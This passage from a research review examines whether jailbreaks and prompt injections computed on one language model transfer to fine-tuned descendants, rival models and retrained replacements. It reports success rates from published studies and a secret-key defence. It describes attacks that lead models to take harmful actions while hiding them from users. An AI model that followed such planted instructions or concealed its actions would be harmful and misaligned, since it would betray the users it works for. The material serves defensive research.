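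LINAC withstood more attacks than the other image defences that Rusu and colleagues tested, but it requires much more computation. Preparing one small CIFAR-10 picture takes about as much computation as running a very large classifier on it, and they left larger pictures for future work. Gmail's case was unusually favourable because a transformation that needs very little computation changed the model's weaknesses without making the file types hard to recognise.

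## Measurements on language models: do related models share weaknesses?

Prompts that defeat one language model's safeguards often work on models fine-tuned from it, and sometimes on models from other companies. A replacement's robustness seems to matter more than how much it differs from the old model. Image attacks on models that also read pictures are the main exception, since they seldom transfer even between closely related models. Nobody appears to have published a test of hidden data, or of deliberately re-randomised training, across successive versions of a language model.

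### Why the question changes

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining takes so much computation that most companies start from a model someone else has published. Fine-tuning takes much less, and Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters in about 45 minutes each on eight processors. An owner whose model leaks is therefore likely to fine-tune the same pretrained model again, whereas most of the replacement image classifiers described so far started from new random weights.

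The attacks are different too. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in an email, web page or file, which the model follows while working for someone else. Attackers can compute either kind of attack from a model's parameters, but they can also write it by hand and rely on the model's tendency to follow instructions. A useful replacement must also follow instructions, so a handwritten attack may work on it even if its parameters are very different.

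### Weaknesses inherited through fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues measured how many weaknesses survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight published chat models with safeguards, training each one separately on five sets of general, coding or mathematics examples. Fine-tuning left the safeguards largely intact, and the new models still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. For each base model, the researchers then computed jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests without access to its five fine-tuned versions, and tried the jailbreaks on those versions.

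The table shows the average share of requests that succeeded. The first results column covers a standard method with full access to the fine-tuned model. The other two cover attacks computed on the base model, using the same standard method and the strongest method in the study.

| Base model | Standard method, on the fine-tuned model | Standard method, on the base | Strongest method, on the base |
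|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 24% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 9% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 12% | 76% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 44% | 17% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 30% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 65% | 24% | 67% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70% | 40% | 86% |

With the standard method, jailbreaks built on the base model succeeded against the fine-tuned model between about a third and just over half as often as jailbreaks built on the fine-tuned model. These figures count a request as a failure if the jailbreak did not work on the base, so the transfer rate as defined for image classifiers would be higher. The strongest method worked better with access to only the base than the standard method did with full access to the fine-tuned model, so keeping the fine-tuned parameters secret gave little protection.

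With the standard method, attacks worked clearly better on models that shared a base with the one used to compute them. When Tan and colleagues computed prompts jointly on Llama 2 7B and a close relative, the prompts worked 40% of the time on descendants of Llama 2 7B but only 1–22% of the time on descendants of the other seven models. The lowest rate was on descendants of Llama 2 13B, which comes from the same developer and generation as Llama 2 7B. The gap was smaller with the strongest method. Attacks computed on an unrelated base usually did worse than those computed on the target's own base, but many still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and in one case the unrelated base produced the better attacks.

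Further training gave only a little protection. The strongest attack method's average success rate fell from 75% to 67% after an extra round of training on human preferences. Adding examples designed to teach the models to recognise harmful intent brought it down to between 47% and 72%, depending on the base model. Storing the parameters at lower precision hardly changed the success rate.

These experiments test attacks built on a base model against its descendants. After a leak, the attacker would more often hold one descendant and attack another. Both descendants have changed from the base, perhaps in different ways, so attacks built on the leaked one could transfer less well than attacks built on the base. But when the base is public, as it was for all eight models, the attacker can build attacks on it instead.

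### Transfer between commercial models

Replacing a model with one from another developer avoids the shared base. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of attacks across developers, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that a model would read while coding, operating a computer or using other tools. An attack usually counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

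The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 models in the competition and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally succeeded against.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
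| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that beat a well-defended model exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models can rely on simpler tricks. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which supports the idea that the models share a weakness.

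Most of the table can be explained by assuming that every attack has a strength, every model has a threshold, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the threshold. An attack that beats the most robust model then beats all the others, while attacks on a weak model work only on models that are about as weak. Under this assumption, two models with the same threshold fail against exactly the same attacks, so replacing one with the other stops none of those attacks, no matter who trained the models.

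The real models were not quite so uniform. Between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 failed on a less robust model. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, because an attack does not always work twice even on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, the researchers could guarantee only that at least half of the attacks succeeded again when rerun on their original target.

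The direction of the switch matters to an owner. Replacing Qwen3 VL with an equally weak model from another company would have left between a quarter and two-thirds of the known attacks working, while replacing it with Claude Opus 4.5 would have stopped them all. Switching from Claude Opus 4.5 to any other model in the test would have let through about half or more of the attacks that had beaten it, along with many that it had resisted. A different model that is no more robust is therefore a poor replacement, and a less robust one can be worse than keeping the leaked model.

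The test also included two successive versions from one developer. Of all the attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the newer model, because some attacks were chosen because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were chosen that way for Gemini 3 Pro. It also cannot show whether the newer model did better because it was different from the old one or because it had better defences, though the other results suggest better defences.

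None of the competitors had the commercial models' parameters. They wrote attacks by hand, watched how the models responded, and could adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on another. This adaptation may have inflated the transfer rates. An attacker with leaked parameters could still write attacks by hand, but could also compute attacks that exploit one model's peculiarities. Computed attacks might transfer less well, as those made with the standard method did in Tan and colleagues' tests.

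### Similar models, similar weaknesses

Factors other than robustness also affect transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts, collected ten responses to each, and scored how harmful and useful the responses were.

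To measure how alike two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, they found every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts for which the model's internal values are closest. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. If each model has a million pairs and the two share half a million, the similarity is 0.5/1.5, or a third.

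Among the 380 source-target pairs, no two highly similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar models showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score does not guarantee safety. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on the other. They did not measure the share of attacks that transfer, so their results can be used to rank replacements but not to estimate how many attacks each would stop.

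If similarity matters, an owner needs to know how different independently trained models are. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public collections. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

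Wrong answers are not equally tempting, so two models could choose the same one without having similar internals. The trend with accuracy is harder to explain away. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply by being right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

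Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or about 81%, of them. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

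Results from 2026 mostly agree:

- On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.
- In a test of Colombian law, models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, less than the best single model's 90.5%.
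- *FinGREAT* compares models on sorting 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 errors and had 27 in common, compared with two or three if their errors had been independent. Ambiguous passages may account for part of the overlap.

The overlap is large by human standards. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But it is not complete. In the legal test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models, and *FinGREAT* (2026) found only two passages that all 44 of its models got wrong.

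*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found much less overlap between two leading models. It scored how far models' answers strayed on 62 tasks. The weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another, but the correlation between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12. How alike two models look therefore depends on the task, so an owner can't assume that the figure for one task applies to attacks.

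### Shared representations

Models might make similar mistakes because their internal representations are similar. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models converge on a common internal representation as they become more capable. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence is strongest for local similarity, meaning that larger models increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours. Angell and colleagues used a measure of local similarity. It is still unclear whether the representations also converge as a whole.

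Two other studies limit the hypothesis further. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a small study of four models, found signs of convergence that depended on architecture and may largely reflect shared training text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity among trained models and among untrained ones, using a score that is 1 for identical representations. Untrained models scored 0.86 and trained ones 0.61, so by this measure much of the similarity comes from the architecture, and training makes models less alike. Changing the architecture as well as the data may therefore help an owner who wants a different model, but neither study tested attacks.

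### New seeds

A new random seed is the smallest change an owner could make when pretraining a model again. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. Training followed much the same course whatever the seed, apart from a few outlying runs.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds per size to measure how much the models' predictions differed. For each position in a text, they compared the probabilities p and q that two models gave to every possible next word:

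difference = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum is zero if the predictions are identical. The models quickly became more alike until about step 256 of training, as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

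After training, models from different seeds gave similar predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions for rare words were further apart at the end of training than at the start. A new seed might therefore do more against computed attacks that contain unusual strings than against attacks in plain English. This is a guess, because Fehlauer and colleagues did not test attacks, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. If models continue to converge at larger sizes, a new seed would also change less in the models that are most expensive to pretrain again.

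### Image attacks that do not transfer

Some language models also accept pictures. In a common design, an image-reading network turns the picture into numbers, and a small connecting network passes these to the language model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 such models with pictures computed to make them answer harmful requests. The pictures always worked on the models they were made for and almost never on others, even when the two models shared an image-reading network or a language model. Computing a picture jointly on eight models did not make it more likely to work on others.

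The researchers found partial transfer only between near-copies. They started several models from identical weights and trained some on additional data. A picture made for the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Further training also weakened the attack. A picture made for a model after one pass through its data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% for a picture with no attack.

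This is the reverse of Tan and colleagues' finding that text jailbreaks survive fine-tuning, and it would help an owner who can retrain only briefly. But the protection depended on the attacker having few close relatives of the target. When Schaeffer and colleagues computed pictures on eight very similar models together, the attack on a ninth worked nearly as well as a direct one. Only a target that had gone through an additional training stage resisted the joint attack. An attacker with a leaked model could produce relatives by training copies of it a little further, so most replacements made by brief retraining would probably not resist for long.

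*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers an explanation. Text is the input that all these models learn to process in similar ways, while a picture acts more like a direct change to the language model's internal values, which each model arranges differently. If one model's internal values are a randomly rotated version of another's, the average share of an attack's effect that carries over, ignoring its sign, is about

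√(2/(πH))

where H is the number of internal values. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%.

The same paper tested text attacks on 16 models that can read pictures. The researchers computed each attack on two of the models and tried it on the other 14, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Models with the same language model as the source seemed more vulnerable, while the choice of image-reading network made little difference. Replacing only the image-reading network would therefore probably give little protection against text attacks. Image attacks sometimes transfer too, as results with the hardened image-reading networks FARE and SimCLIP showed.

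### A secret key before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues come closest to testing deliberate re-randomisation, with a defence they propose. Before fine-tuning, the owner uses a secret key to rearrange and rescale some of the base model's parameters in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged. Attacks computed on the public base then worked on 16–34% of requests, down from 63–89%. Accuracy on mathematics problems stayed about the same, at 29% compared with 28%, while the share of valid code fell by three or four percentage points.

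The size of this effect is surprising, because the rearranged base computes the same function as the original and is therefore exactly as vulnerable. The key can help only by changing what happens during fine-tuning. Rearranging alone cannot do that, because ordinary training does not depend on the order of the units and would produce the same model with its units rearranged. Rescaling can affect fine-tuning because it changes how far a training step moves each parameter relative to the others. Fine-tuning an unprotected base with larger steps would show whether that weakens the attacks as much.

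Tan and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to guess the key. The attacker applied a random key to the base model, fine-tuned the result and computed attacks on it, which took about 12 processor-hours per guess. Attacks from the best of ten guesses succeeded 30% of the time on average across three base models, compared with about 25% for attacks that ignored the key. But the attacker used only one key at a time. An attack computed jointly on many models with different keys would test the defence harder, and a similar attack defeated the secret offsets in Gmail's file classifier.

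The defence also addresses a different leak, in which the attacker has the base model but not the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned model leaks, Tan and colleagues accept that an attacker might recover an approximate key. The owner could then choose a new key and fine-tune again, but the researchers did not test whether attacks on the leaked model would work on its replacement.

Such a test would take little compute. Fine-tuning 50 candidates from one 7-billion-parameter base, each with its own key or hidden data, would take about a day and a half on eight processors, at 45 minutes per model. Researchers could then split the candidates between attacker and owner, as they could with Ding and colleagues' pool of image classifiers. They would first have to decide what hidden data should do in a model without classes. They could vary the examples that teach the model to refuse, but an attack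 that relies on the model's general tendency to follow instructions might work on every candidate.
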